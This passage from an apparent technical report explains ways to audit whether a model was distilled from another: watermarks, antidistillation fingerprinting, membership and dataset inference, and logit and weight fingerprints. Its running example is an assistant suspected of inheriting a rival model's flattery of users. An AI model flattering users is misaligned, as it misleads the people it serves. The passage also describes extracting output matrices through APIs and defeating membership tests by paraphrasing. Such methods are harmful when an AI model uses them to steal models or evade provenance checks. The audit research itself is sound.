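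That is not enough. The owner's prompts contain marked text, which is unusually rich in green tokens, and any competent model sometimes repeats phrases from its prompt. A model that never trained on marked text will therefore produce too many green tokens by copying. When Sander and colleagues removed repeated combinations but ignored copying, the closed-model test gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for students that had never trained on marked text, wrongly identifying them as trained on it with near certainty.

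The remedy is to skip any token whose preceding tokens already appeared in the prompt or, for open models, earlier in the text fed to the student. With this rule, the average p-value for students not trained on the marked outputs was 0.42 for closed models and 0.46 for open ones, close to the 0.5 expected from a valid test. An auditor who receives a tiny p-value from a teacher's company should first ask how the company handled copying.

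### Marks in commercial models

A green list changes the teacher's probabilities, which can make the text worse. Other marks avoid this by changing only the source of randomness. In the Gumbel-max scheme, the key and the preceding tokens determine a pseudo-random number R_v between 0 and 1 for each candidate token v, and the teacher picks the token with the largest R_v^(1/p_v), where p_v is v's ordinary probability. Averaged over keys, each token still has probability p_v of being chosen, but the chosen tokens tend to have high values of R, which the owner can check.

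Even a mark this gentle can survive training. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested three marks of this type, including SynthID, which Google uses in Gemini. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on roughly 2,000 to 2,400 marked mathematical solutions from a larger reasoning model. All three marks passed to the students, with p-values below 10⁻¹³. The conditions were favorable because the weights were open, the training text was known, and all of it was marked.

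Marks of this type are entering widespread use. Future Claude models will write text with a version of SynthID to comply with the EU AI Act, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic commits to marking from launch for models released in the EU on or after August 2, 2026. Anthropic presents the mark as a way to recognize Claude's text, not as a defense against distillation, but the *TextSeal* results suggest it could serve as both.

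The mark would be incomplete evidence of distillation. It is sparse wherever the model has little choice of words, as in code and factual answers, which are among the outputs developers most want to train on. It also doesn't identify the customer. And once people publish marked text, a developer can scrape it from the web, so a positive test wouldn't show that the developer had bought replies from Anthropic or broken its terms.

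### Choosing the tokens that a student will learn from

A green list gives every green token the same bonus, even tokens that make little sense in context. This damages the text, and the bonus doesn't depend on what a student will learn. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) instead favors the tokens that should leave the strongest trace.

The company doesn't know which model the student will be, so it uses a small stand-in, the proxy. Let q_t be the proxy's probability for token t, and let L be its total probability for all the green tokens at that step. Fine-tuning the proxy on t moves its weights along the gradient of log q_t, so to first order it changes L in proportion to

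⟨∇ log q_t, ∇L⟩.

This is the same kind of inner product as in the argument for why a student steps toward its teacher. Here the company deliberately uses it to pick the training examples that push a student toward green tokens.

Calculating it for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. Xu and colleagues assume that training can change all the logits about equally easily and independently, and the expression then reduces to a simple score:

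Δ_t = q_t(1 − L) if t is green, and Δ_t = −q_t L if it isn't.

The teacher adds λΔ_t to its score for each token, where λ sets the strength of the mark. If the proxy gives the green tokens a total probability of 0.6, Δ_t is +0.2 for a green token with probability 0.5, −0.18 for a non-green token with probability 0.3, and only +0.0004 for a green token with probability 0.001. An ordinary green list would raise the scores of both green tokens by the same amount.

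In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek answered the 7,473 grade-school math problems in the GSM8K training set. The proxy was Qwen2.5-3B, and the student was either the same model or Llama-3.2-3B, from a different family. The test used g, the fine-tuned student's average probability of choosing a green token over n contexts, no two of which ended in the same two tokens. Half the vocabulary was green, so a student not trained on the marked outputs should average 0.5, and the p-value is at most exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²).

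At equal teacher accuracy, the new method lowered the typical p-value from 0.09 to 0.01. In a second comparison, which is more useful to an auditor, the researchers trained 100 students on text with each kind of mark and 100 control students on unmarked text. They tested the students under realistic conditions, with access only to the students' replies, no knowledge of the training text, and a proxy from a different model family than the student. At a threshold that flagged none of the controls, the new method detected 55 percent of the marked students, while the green list detected 24 percent. With only 100 controls, zero false alarms is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent. The researchers also set the threshold using the same models they scored.

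The gain over green lists is real, but a mark this strong makes the teacher less accurate. The teacher solved 67 percent of the problems (66 percent with the green list), compared with about 80 percent under a lighter version of the mark. Few companies would accept that drop for paying customers. Xu and colleagues suggest marking only the replies to suspicious accounts, but marked text may then be a small share of the student's training data, in which case both methods left only a weak trace. The advantage over green lists also mostly disappeared when the company knew the exact training text and the student differed from the proxy.

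Another approach, still at an early stage, is to plant the signature in the teacher's weights. The company fine-tunes the teacher so that whenever one of a few chosen neurons is active, the probabilities of a secret set of tokens rise or fall in a fixed pattern, and then looks for that pattern in the suspect model. In a first small trial, the pattern appeared in a student trained on the teacher's token probabilities, but the result for a student trained on sampled text missed the threshold. Most outside developers have only sampled text, so the method is not yet much use against them.

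A company could also rewrite the teacher's reasoning before sending it out. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) sets targets for such a scheme. For some small ε, the test should miss at most a share ε of marked students and flag at most a share ε of clean ones, and neither the teacher nor the student should lose more than ε in accuracy. The 55 percent detection rate above falls far short of that standard.

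### From the mark to the trait

A valid positive test shows that marked outputs were in the suspect's training data, perhaps by way of another model. This is more rigorous evidence of training than similar behavior is, but it doesn't show which of the teacher's dispositions the suspect inherited. The company also has to mark the outputs before anyone collects them. Otherwise, it has to rely on weaker methods such as membership tests. Later training can weaken the trace.

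The company could tie the trace to the trait by marking only the model version that has the trait. Suppose the rival offers a plain version of its model and a flattering one, and marks only the flattering version's replies. A positive test would then show that the assistant had trained on text from a flattering teacher, which is more informative than knowing only which company the text came from. This would require a separate key for the flattering version.

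Finding the mark in the assistant still wouldn't establish that the teacher's outputs caused its flattery, because either can pass to the student without the other. In the owl experiments, a preference for eagles passed to the student but one for dolphins didn't. A mark in the dolphin teacher's numbers could have passed anyway. The assistant might also carry the mark but flatter users for an unrelated reason, such as its developer's own preference training.

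A stronger trace also doesn't mean that the model inherited more of the trait. In the 2024 green-list experiments, full fine-tuning left a much stronger trace (p-value about 10⁻³²) than a memory-saving form of LoRA (about 10⁻¹¹). The owl preference, however, generally transferred more easily under LoRA. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and data, but it gives no reason to treat a p-value as a measure of how much of a trait was inherited.

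A comparison between students could support the causal claim. If the rival randomly assigned customers to the plain or the flattering version and gave each version its own key, the marks would later show which version each student was trained on. If students of the flattering version flattered more than students of the plain one, that would be good evidence that they had inherited the trait. The comparison would require a fair number of independent students.

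A company can also use a habit as the mark. *Asking Back* (2026) proposes a habit of asking clarifying questions as the marker that students inherit. In *Radioactive Feedback*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) planted habits through a teacher that scores the student's answers from 0 to 100 but never writes any for it. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. For each of several habits, the teacher's scoring secretly favors one option, such as "So" over "Therefore" before a conclusion, or one programming strategy over another. If an answer would otherwise score at least 60, the teacher adds 5 points when it shows the favored option and subtracts 5 when it shows the opposite one.

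Each marked student had a control student, which the same teacher scored without the secret preferences. The marked students chose the preferred option more often than their controls in every setting. The difference ranged from 6 to 65 percentage points when the teacher planted a single habit and from about 8 to 15 points when it planted four together. The trace here is a behavioral trait, and the comparison with the control students shows that the teacher's scores caused it.

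Detecting these habits in a suspect is harder than detecting a green list, because models that weren't trained on the marked outputs can also favor "So" over "Therefore", or the reverse. To account for this, Li and colleagues compared each suspect with 100 reference models trained without the secret preferences. All eight marked students scored above every reference model, and none of 40 models from other families crossed the threshold. With 100 reference models, the p-value can't fall below 1/101, however strong the habit is. The reference models also came from the same family as the student and used the same training recipe, which an outsider may not be able to reproduce.

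Finding such a planted habit in the flattering assistant would show that at least one of the rival's dispositions had reached it through training. That would make it more plausible that the flattery had come the same way. But flattery has many other possible explanations, unlike the planted habit, which the company chose because it is arbitrary and has few.

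## Membership tests and dataset inference on a teacher's outputs

If a teacher's outputs carry no mark, the teacher's company can still check whether the suspect model predicts them unusually well. A model usually predicts text from its training data a little better than similar text it wasn't trained on. A membership test checks for this difference in a single text, and dataset inference checks for it across a whole collection.

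### The loss on a single text

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, posed the problem for classifiers: given one record and a model's predictions, decide whether the record was in the training data. For a language model, the relevant predictions are the probabilities it gives to the tokens of the text. Averaging their negative logarithms gives the loss of a text x with n tokens:

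L(x) = −(1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The simplest test declares x a training text if L(x) falls below a threshold. This flags a lot of text that is merely easy to predict, such as legal boilerplate. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, compared the raw loss with several scores that correct for easiness, including these two:

- The zlib score divides the loss by the text's size after compression with zlib, a standard compression program. Repetitive text compresses well and is easy to predict, so a low loss counts for less there.
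- Min-K averages the negative log-probabilities of only the K percent of tokens that the model considered least likely.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.01. The average loss over all four tokens is 1.41, while Min-K with K = 25 uses only the last token and is 4.61. If training on the text raised that token's probability to 0.05, the loss would fall to 1.00 and Min-K to 3.00. Min-K focuses on the least likely tokens, whose probabilities have the most room to rise when a model memorizes a text.

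All three scores performed close to chance on most pretraining data. Duan and colleagues applied them to Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights, whose training text is public. For the largest model, the AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.53 on six of seven kinds of text and 0.68 to 0.69 on the seventh, code from GitHub. Pretraining usually uses each text in a huge collection about once, which leaves little trace. Seen and unseen text are also hard to tell apart because they overlap. On average, 32.5 percent of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia articles also occurred in the training data.

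Some earlier successes of membership tests came from comparing texts of different ages. Min-K had reached an AUROC of about 0.7 at separating older Wikipedia articles from ones written after Pythia's training. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia et al., 2024) replaced the older articles with other older articles that Pythia's developers had held out of training. Pythia had trained on neither group, but the AUROC was still 0.7, so Min-K was apparently detecting the articles' age.

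A test that requires much more compute does somewhat better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models on random halves of larger text collections, so that some of these shadow models had trained on any given text and others hadn't. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) computes which group the suspect model's loss on that text fits better. With 128 shadow models, the AUROC stayed below 0.7 at every model size under typical training, and it was 0.55 for the largest model, which had a billion weights. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.74. Fine-tuning data may therefore be easier to detect, since developers often train on it several times.

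Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, evaluated 18 tests on OLMo 2, an open model family with public training data for every stage. They matched seen and unseen texts for wording and, where possible, for date and quality. The best tests had an average AUROC of 0.68, and one of them was the old zlib score. The kind of text mattered more than the training stage, as the averages for the eight more effective tests show:

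| Text | Stage of training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | Pretraining | 0.50 |
| Web pages | Pretraining | 0.62 |
| Stack Overflow questions and answers | Mid-training | 0.61 |
| WildChat (users' conversations with ChatGPT) | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.62 |
| Preference data based on WildChat | Preference optimization | 0.50 |
| Competition math | Reinforcement learning | 0.74 |
| Grade-school math | Mid-training | 0.88 |
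| Grade-school math, step by step | Reinforcement learning | 0.90 |

Worked mathematics is the easiest kind of text for these tests to detect, and it is among the outputs developers most want from a teacher. But flattery mostly appears in conversation, and the tests are not much better than guessing on single conversations.

### Pooling many weak signals

Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many texts. Pratyush Maini and colleagues introduced it for classifiers in 2021. They also proved, in a simplified setting, that the accuracy of tests on single records approaches chance as the training set grows. A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs where its answer switches from one class to another. Training tends to push the training examples away from this boundary, while new examples lie closer to it. The researchers estimated each example's distance using random walks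 toward the boundary, then tested whether the owner's data lay farther away, on average, than comparable data that the model had not been trained on.

Language models have no such boundary between a few classes, so Maini and colleagues built the 2024 version from membership scores:

1. The owner supplies a suspect set, which the developer may have used, and a held-out set of similar texts that the developer can't have seen. The auditor splits each set into parts A and B.
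2. For every text in the A parts, the auditor computes 52 membership scores from the suspect model's probabilities, including the loss, zlib and Min-K.
3. A linear regression learns to combine the scores, with the suspect texts labeled 0 and the held-out texts labeled 1. This step is necessary because a score that works on one kind of text often fails on another.
4. The auditor applies the combined score to the B parts and uses a t-test to check whether the suspect texts average lower than the held-out ones. The null hypothesis is that they don't.

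Pooling works because random variation between texts averages out while a systematic difference remains. If a single-text test has an AUROC of 0.55, the average scores of the two groups differ by roughly d = 0.18 standard deviations. With m texts on each side, the test statistic is about

z ≈ d√(m/2),

or 1.3 for 100 texts and 4.0 for 1,000. The larger sample turns almost worthless evidence into a p-value of about 0.00004.

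With 1,000 texts per set, Maini and colleagues detected training on all 20 subsets of Pythia's data at a threshold of p < 0.1, and many p-values were below 10⁻³⁰. When they compared two groups of held-out texts, p was always above 0.1. But a threshold of 0.1 is lenient for an accusation, because even a valid test would flag one in ten models that weren't trained on the data. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) likewise concludes that membership tests work on language models only when the tester has many documents.

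### The held-out text has to match

The t-test detects any difference between the two sets, whether or not training on one of them caused it. If the sets differ even slightly for another reason, pooling makes that difference significant too.

Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, showed that slight differences between the tested texts and the held-out texts can produce a false positive. They divided a single blogger's posts at random into three groups. They fine-tuned a Pythia model on the first group, then ran dataset inference on the second, which the model had never been trained on, with the third as the held-out set. A classifier trained to tell the second and third groups apart from the text alone had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.59. Dataset inference still wrongly identified the second group as training data in all five versions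 of the experiment, with p-values of 0.002 or less. Each post has its own subject and vocabulary, so even a random division leaves slight differences between groups. A data owner could also produce a false positive deliberately by choosing a mismatched held-out set.

Standard benchmarks cause the same problem. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) used three methods to test whether models had trained on particular benchmarks, and 201 of their 335 audits were correct. Dataset inference flagged the training questions of MMLU and DROP, two widely used benchmarks, in all three sizes of OLMo 2, although none of these models had trained on them. This probably happened because a benchmark's training and test questions differ in difficulty or style.

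Zhang and colleagues, who object generally that nobody can retrain a commercial model without the disputed text, also raise a problem that better matching can't solve. Suppose J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model that never trained on the novels would still have trained on reviews and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter, so it would predict the published version better than the one with the other name. Publishing a text changes other texts that a developer may collect. An unpublished draft doesn't have this effect, so it is not a fair held-out text even if its quality is identical.

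### Canaries and synthetic held-out texts

Zhang and colleagues accept a test based on canaries, random strings that an owner inserts into the data before release. For example, a newspaper could put a random nine-digit number in the hidden code of each article. To test a model later, the newspaper computes the model's loss on the real number and on the other numbers it could have drawn, and accuses the developer only if the real number's loss is among the k lowest.

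For any fixed model, at most k of the N possible strings can rank in the top k. If the model didn't train on the canary, the owner's random draw was independent of the model, so the false positive rate, which is the chance of drawing one of those k strings, is at most k/N. To keep that rate at or below 1 percent, the test requires the real string to rank in the top 1 percent. The owner needs no shadow models and no knowledge of the training data. However, the string must carry no useful information, because otherwise people might repeat it elsewhere, as they did with Harry Potter's name.

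A company could add random strings to its teacher model's replies, but customers would see them and a developer could easily delete them. A green-list watermark avoids this by spreading the randomness over ordinary word choices. Zhang and colleagues also accept long verbatim reproduction of a text as evidence. Such evidence is rarely available because, as Xu and colleagues point out, models appear to regurgitate very little of their training data.

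Owners who published their text without a canary need other text to compare it with, and Zhao and colleagues propose generating it. They cut the owner's documents into short snippets, fine-tune a language model on some of them and have it write new endings for the rest. The real endings serve as the suspect set and the generated endings as the held-out set. Generated text still differs slightly from real text, so they train two classifiers to tell the endings apart. One uses only the text, while the other also uses the suspect model's membership scores. If the second classifier is significantly more accurate, the suspect model was probably trained on the real text.

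This corrected the blog experiment, with p = 0.01 for posts the model had trained on and 0.13 for posts it hadn't. At a threshold of 0.05, it also gave the right answer for both seen and unseen text in all 16 tested subsets of Pythia's data. Four of the 16 unseen sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so the 2024 method's threshold of 0.1 would have wrongly flagged them as training data.

The method also needs a lot of text to train the generator. With 2,000 texts per set, Zarzecki and colleagues got only 12 of 32 audits right, which is worse than flipping a coin. They got 23 right when they used artificial endings from a generator trained on nearly all of the available text.

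### Fresh replies as the held-out set

A company with a teacher model is better placed to run these tests than a newspaper or a novelist, because it owns the model that generates the text. It can check its logs for the replies it served to a suspicious account, then sample another reply to each prompt from the same model and keep it private. The served and private replies are random draws from the same distribution, a match most text owners can't provide.

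If the suspect never trained on the served replies, each reply in a pair is equally likely to have the lower loss, however easy the prompt is and whatever else the suspect trained on. With 1,000 different prompts, the served reply should have the lower loss about 500 times, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 16. If it has the lower loss 550 times, the p-value is slightly under one in a thousand. As with a canary, the randomness comes from the owner's own sampling, so the calculation doesn't require any models known not to have trained on the served replies.

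The calculation holds only if both replies come from the same source. The company has to keep the version of the teacher that served the original replies, along with its system prompt, sampling settings and filters from that time. An update to any of these could make the fresh replies slightly different, which would bring back the false positives of the blog experiment. If the teacher always picks its most probable token, the fresh reply is usually identical to the served one, so there is nothing to compare. As with a watermark, a positive result wouldn't show that the developer had bought the replies, since customers may have posted them on the web.

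It is also hard to distinguish a served reply from a fresh reply to the same prompt. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests frequently flag close neighbors of real training records, and they argue that an accused company could use this to discredit the test in front of a judge. The two replies are close neighbors, and a student that has learned the teacher's style will predict both well, so only its memory of the exact wording can separate them.

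Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, use a comparison that keeps the stylistic evidence. The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B, and the suspects were fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B. Chen and Du trained 50 shadow models on the teacher's step-by-step reasoning and another 50 on reference answers to the same kinds of questions. For each of 500 questions, they measured how well each model predicted the teacher's reasoning and computed which group of shadow models the suspect resembled more.

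On single questions, the AUROC was only 0.64 to 0.67. Adding up the evidence from all 500 questions raised it to 1.000, and the test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent one. The p-value can't fall below 1/51, or about 0.02, because the test ranks the suspect against 50 independent shadow models.

This is the most direct evidence that pooling works for distillation, but Chen and Du trained no shadow models on a third model's reasoning. A suspect that had learned step-by-step explanations from some other teacher might therefore look more like the distilled group than the independent one. An auditor can use this design to show that a model learned from text like this teacher's, but would also need shadow models trained on rival teachers' outputs to show that it learned from this teacher in particular. The auditor also has to guess the suspect's base model and training recipe,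 and pay to train the shadow models.

All of these tests are easiest with the suspect's token probabilities. One of Chen and Du's scores uses only the suspect's top choice for each next token, but the auditor still has to place the teacher's text in the suspect's reply and read the continuation at every position. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* and *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) describe tests that need only generated text. The second paper's method fine-tunes the suspect on part of the disputed collection and measures how much its outputs change, so the suspect's developer has to offer fine-tuning. In the flattery dispute, the rival can't compute the assistant's loss on its replies. Maini and colleagues assign that job to an arbiter, such as a law enforcement agency, that can obtain the losses from the developer.

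### Rewritten, filtered and unlogged replies

Membership scores depend on exact wording, so a developer can weaken them by having another model paraphrase the teacher's replies. Duan and colleagues altered a small fraction of the tokens in training texts, and the tests classified the altered versions as unseen, often more confidently than text that was actually unseen. In Chen and Du's experiment, paraphrasing by the teacher weakened the evidence of distillation, and paraphrasing by a Mistral model weakened it further. The test still flagged every suspect at a threshold of 0.05, although the suspects' scores now lay between those of the two groups of shadow models. Training new shadow models on paraphrased text restored a clear separation, but a real auditor wouldn't know which model had done the paraphrasing.

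Filtering dilutes the evidence. Developers often buy many replies and train on only the best. If the student trained on a fraction f of the replies in the suspect set, the average difference shrinks to f times its size and the test statistic becomes

z ≈ f·d√(m/2).

If the developer kept only a fraction f of the teacher's replies, the auditor needs 1/f² times as many texts for the same certainty. Keeping one reply in ten would raise the number of texts in the earlier example from 1,000 to 100,000. The generated-text method in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) breaks down when the developer used less than half of the samples.

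Sometimes the company has no suspect set. The developer may have bought the replies through a reseller, downloaded them from a public dataset or trained on the outputs of another student. The company could sample new replies and compare the suspect model's loss on them with its loss on human writing. But Zhao and colleagues found that generated text tends to be simpler than human text, so even a model that never trained on the company's replies would often predict them better.

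A negative result is weak evidence that a model did not train on the tested data. Zarzecki and colleagues ran dataset inference on seven medical models that had trained on MedQA, a dataset of exam questions, and the test failed to detect the training in any of them.

### Traces of the teacher's own training data

A student can also reveal what its teacher trained on, even if the student never saw that data. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) trained teachers on 30,000 small images, used them to assign class probabilities to about 15,000 other images, and trained students on those probabilities. They then applied LiRA to the students to infer which images the teacher had trained on, using shadow models that went through the same teacher and student training.

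For many images, including one of a red parrot, the attack worked almost as well on the student as on the teacher. From predictions on ten other images, the researchers could tell with 73 percent accuracy whether the parrot image had been in the teacher's training set. Only two of the ten showed birds. Most of the others had similar red colors, and a teacher trained on the parrot image gave them a slightly higher probability of being birds.

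The experiment predates the owl experiments and showed something similar, since information about parrots passed through pictures of other things. It also makes membership tests harder to interpret. If a suspect model appears to have trained on a company's private documents, its developer may have obtained the documents or distilled a model that had trained on them.

A company could use this to test a suspect model for traces of the teacher's secret training data, which would help when the served replies are missing from the logs. But the experiment's conditions were favorable. The models were small, the attack normally used 100 shadow models, and the students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which outside developers rarely get.

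### Evidence about texts and evidence about traits

Membership tests and dataset inference support the training claim. Like a watermark, they don't show whether a trait passed along with the text.

The fresh-reply comparison controls false accusations best, but it is especially uninformative about traits. The served and fresh replies come from the same teacher and are equally flattering on average. If the student has learned to flatter, it should predict both better, and the subtraction removes that improvement, leaving only memory of particular sentences. Chen and Du's comparison retains more of the teacher's general manner, but it can't separate flattery from any other stylistic habit.

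The conditions that make membership easy to detect also differ from those that help a trait transfer. Membership signals grow when a model is trained on the same text repeatedly, but the preference in the owl experiments built up from small effects across thousands of different replies. A model trained for one pass over a million replies could therefore acquire a strong trait and keep only very weak traces of any single reply. Paraphrasing has a similar result when the text openly displays the trait. For example, rewording a flattering answer can remove the wording that the test needs and keep the flattery.

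The rival could learn somewhat more about the trait's origin by running dataset inference separately on different kinds of replies. A positive result for conversations full of praise would show that the assistant had trained on flattering text, which would make inheritance more plausible than a positive result for mathematics alone. A negative result for the conversations would be harder to interpret, because the tests work less well on chats. On OLMo 2, the better tests had AUROCs near 0.9 for grade-school math and about 0.6 for chats, so the rival might detect the math and miss the conversations even if the assistant had trained on both.

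## Logit fingerprints: identifying a model from its output probabilities

An auditor investigating whether the flattering assistant learned from the rival's replies would first want to know whether the two companies started from the same base model, since hidden traits pass much more easily between models that share one. Developers don't always disclose their base model. On public model-sharing platforms, naming it is optional and nobody verifies the answer, according to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026). But an auditor who can read enough of a language model's token probabilities can recognize its last layer, because that layer constrains every set of probabilities the model produces.

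### A thin slice of a large space

To choose the next token, a language model condenses the preceding text into a hidden vector h of d numbers. It multiplies h by an output matrix W, which has one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary, and gets the logits:

ℓ = Wh = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h_d w_d,

where w₁ to w_d are the columns of W. A different prompt changes h but not W. Every logit vector is therefore a weighted sum of the same d columns, and all of them lie in a d-dimensional subspace of the V-dimensional space.

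Suppose d = 4,096 and V = 128,000, which is about the size of Meta's Llama 3 8B. A list of 128,000 numbers could vary in 128,000 independent ways, but this model's logits vary in only 4,096. Two groups independently used this fact to extract information from commercial models: Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, and Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The fingerprint test works like this:

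1. The auditor collects complete logit vectors for 4,096 different prompts. If none of them is a weighted sum of the others, they span the whole subspace.
2. To check the dimension, the auditor collects about 1,000 more and computes the singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary in each independent direction. The first 4,096 are sizable and the rest are close to zero.
3. To test a new output ℓ, the auditor finds the weighted sum of the collected vectors that comes closest to it. The remaining distance, the residual, is almost zero if ℓ came from the same output matrix.

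A chance match is practically impossible because an output from an unrelated model would have to satisfy 128,000 − 4,096 = 123,904 independent equations. For a vector in a random direction, the residual would be about 98 percent of the vector's length.

Interfaces usually return log-probabilities instead of logits. The two differ only by an amount that is the same for every token, so the auditor can subtract each vector's average and proceed as before.

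Finlayson and colleagues found that an output from one checkpoint of a small Pythia model fit that checkpoint's subspace but not those of the checkpoints just before and after it. Carlini and colleagues recovered the hidden size of five of six open models to within one dimension. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions but effectively uses only 757.

### The ellipse signature

Anyone who has reconstructed the subspace can make fake outputs that lie in it, which weakens it as evidence. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a second constraint that is much harder to copy. Nearly all current models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length, which places it on a sphere, just before multiplying it by the output matrix W. The multiplication stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipsoid within the subspace,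 and the logits lie on its surface. To test an output, the auditor reverses the stretching and checks whether the result has the right length.

The researchers tried this method on four open models. They first projected each model's outputs onto the other models' subspaces so that the linear test could no longer separate them. The model that had produced an output was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. The method even separated OLMo 2 from its second-to-last checkpoint.

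A forger would need about d(d + 3)/2 outputs to determine the ellipsoid. For d = 4,096, that is roughly 8.4 million outputs, compared with 4,096 to determine the subspace. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that collecting enough outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost over $150,000 at September 2025 prices. They also extrapolate that fitting the ellipsoid of a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years, though they warn against taking that figure too literally.

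The signature works better for proving which model produced an output than for tracing a model's ancestry. Any change to the last layers' weights moves the ellipsoid, so a fine-tuned descendant can easily fail the test.

### What an interface has to expose

No major commercial interface returns 128,000 logits per token. In 2024, though, OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the top few tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose, which was enough to work out the other probabilities. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.6, and the auditor adds 10 to the logit of a rare token. If the rare token then becomes 2.2 times as probable as the 0.6 token, its original probability was 0.6 × 2.2/e¹⁰, or about 0.00006. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gives one complete set of output probabilities.

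For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that each full output would take 25,000 API calls to recover and that finding the whole subspace would cost about $500. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo and saw the singular values drop at around 4,600. They guessed that the true hidden size was 4,096 and that corrupted outputs had inflated the count. For under $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered the output matrices of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to an unknown mixing of the columns.

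OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make this harder. In October 2025, Finlayson and colleagues described OpenAI as the only major commercial provider that gave access to log-probabilities, which were available for only a handful of models and through workarounds. OpenAI's reasoning models and Google's newest Gemini models now return no log-probabilities. An auditor who can still set biases can measure how far a token is behind the top choice by raising its bias until it becomes the top choice, but this takes around 800,000 calls per output. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover complete outputs from an interface that doesn't let users set biases.

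The rival therefore can't read the assistant's fingerprint from its replies, but an independent auditor could with some cooperation from the developer. If the suspected base model is open, its output matrix is public, so the auditor doesn't need to reconstruct the subspace. In principle, one prompt and somewhat more than 4,096 log-probabilities would be enough. The first 4,096 or so determine the hidden vector, and the auditor can check whether the rest are consistent with it.

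### Why the fingerprint follows weights and not teaching

When a student trains on a teacher's text, each token changes the student's output matrix by

ΔW = η(y − p)hᵀ,

where η is the step size, p is the student's own probabilities, h is its own hidden vector, and y is 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for all others. The teacher's matrix doesn't appear. It influences the update only through the choice of token, which carries far too little information to rebuild a particular 4,096-dimensional subspace. A student with a different base model can therefore learn the teacher's phrasing, skills and flattery and still keep its own fingerprint.

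Training on the teacher's complete probabilities is a partial exception. A student that reproduced them perfectly would produce outputs in the teacher's subspace. Real students only approximate their teachers, so their outputs should still fail a test that requires a near-zero residual.

A student fine-tuned from the same weights can keep the fingerprint, depending on which layers change. *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Yang and Wu, 2024) tested this with Google's Gemma, whose outputs span a 2,048-dimensional subspace. LoRA on the attention layers didn't change the output matrix, so the fingerprint stayed intact. LoRA of rank r on the output matrix can add at most r dimensions to the subspace. With ranks from 16 to 64, the fine-tuned models' outputs added between 11 and 22 dimensions. A later version of Gemma, with the same structure but different training, added 300 dimensions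 in 300 outputs, so none of its outputs fit the original subspace.

The size of the residual didn't distinguish these cases, since outputs from the models with LoRA on the last layer lay slightly farther from Gemma's subspace than the later version's did. Yang and Wu could recognize the descendants only by counting the new dimensions, which works because LoRA's correction has a low rank. Full fine-tuning can change the output matrix in every direction, and even neighboring Pythia checkpoints fail the test. So although a match is very strong evidence of a shared output layer, a mismatch doesn't rule out common descent.

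### Comparing two sets of weights

An auditor with both models' weights can detect common descent even after full fine-tuning. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test the null hypothesis that the two models started from independent random weights. They explicitly count a distilled student as independent of its teacher if the student started from its own random weights.

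The test relies on the arbitrary order of the hidden units in a layer. A developer could shuffle the units, together with their connections, and the model would behave exactly as before. Random initialization favors no particular order, so two independently started models have no reason to have similar units in the same positions, even if they trained on the same data. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in place. The auditor proceeds as follows:

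1. For each layer, pair every unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the paired units are as similar as possible overall.
2. Compute the rank correlation between the positions of the paired units.
3. Convert it to a p-value. If the models are independent, every pairing is equally likely, so the p-value is exact.
4. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B. For all 69 related pairs, the p-values were too small for the computer to represent (below 10⁻³⁰⁷). One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. The false positive rate equals the threshold the auditor chooses, provided that the training method treated all hidden units alike. Comparing the models' output probabilities was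 much less reliable. By that measure, CodeLlama, a descendant of Llama 2, was farther from Llama 2 than two independently trained models were.

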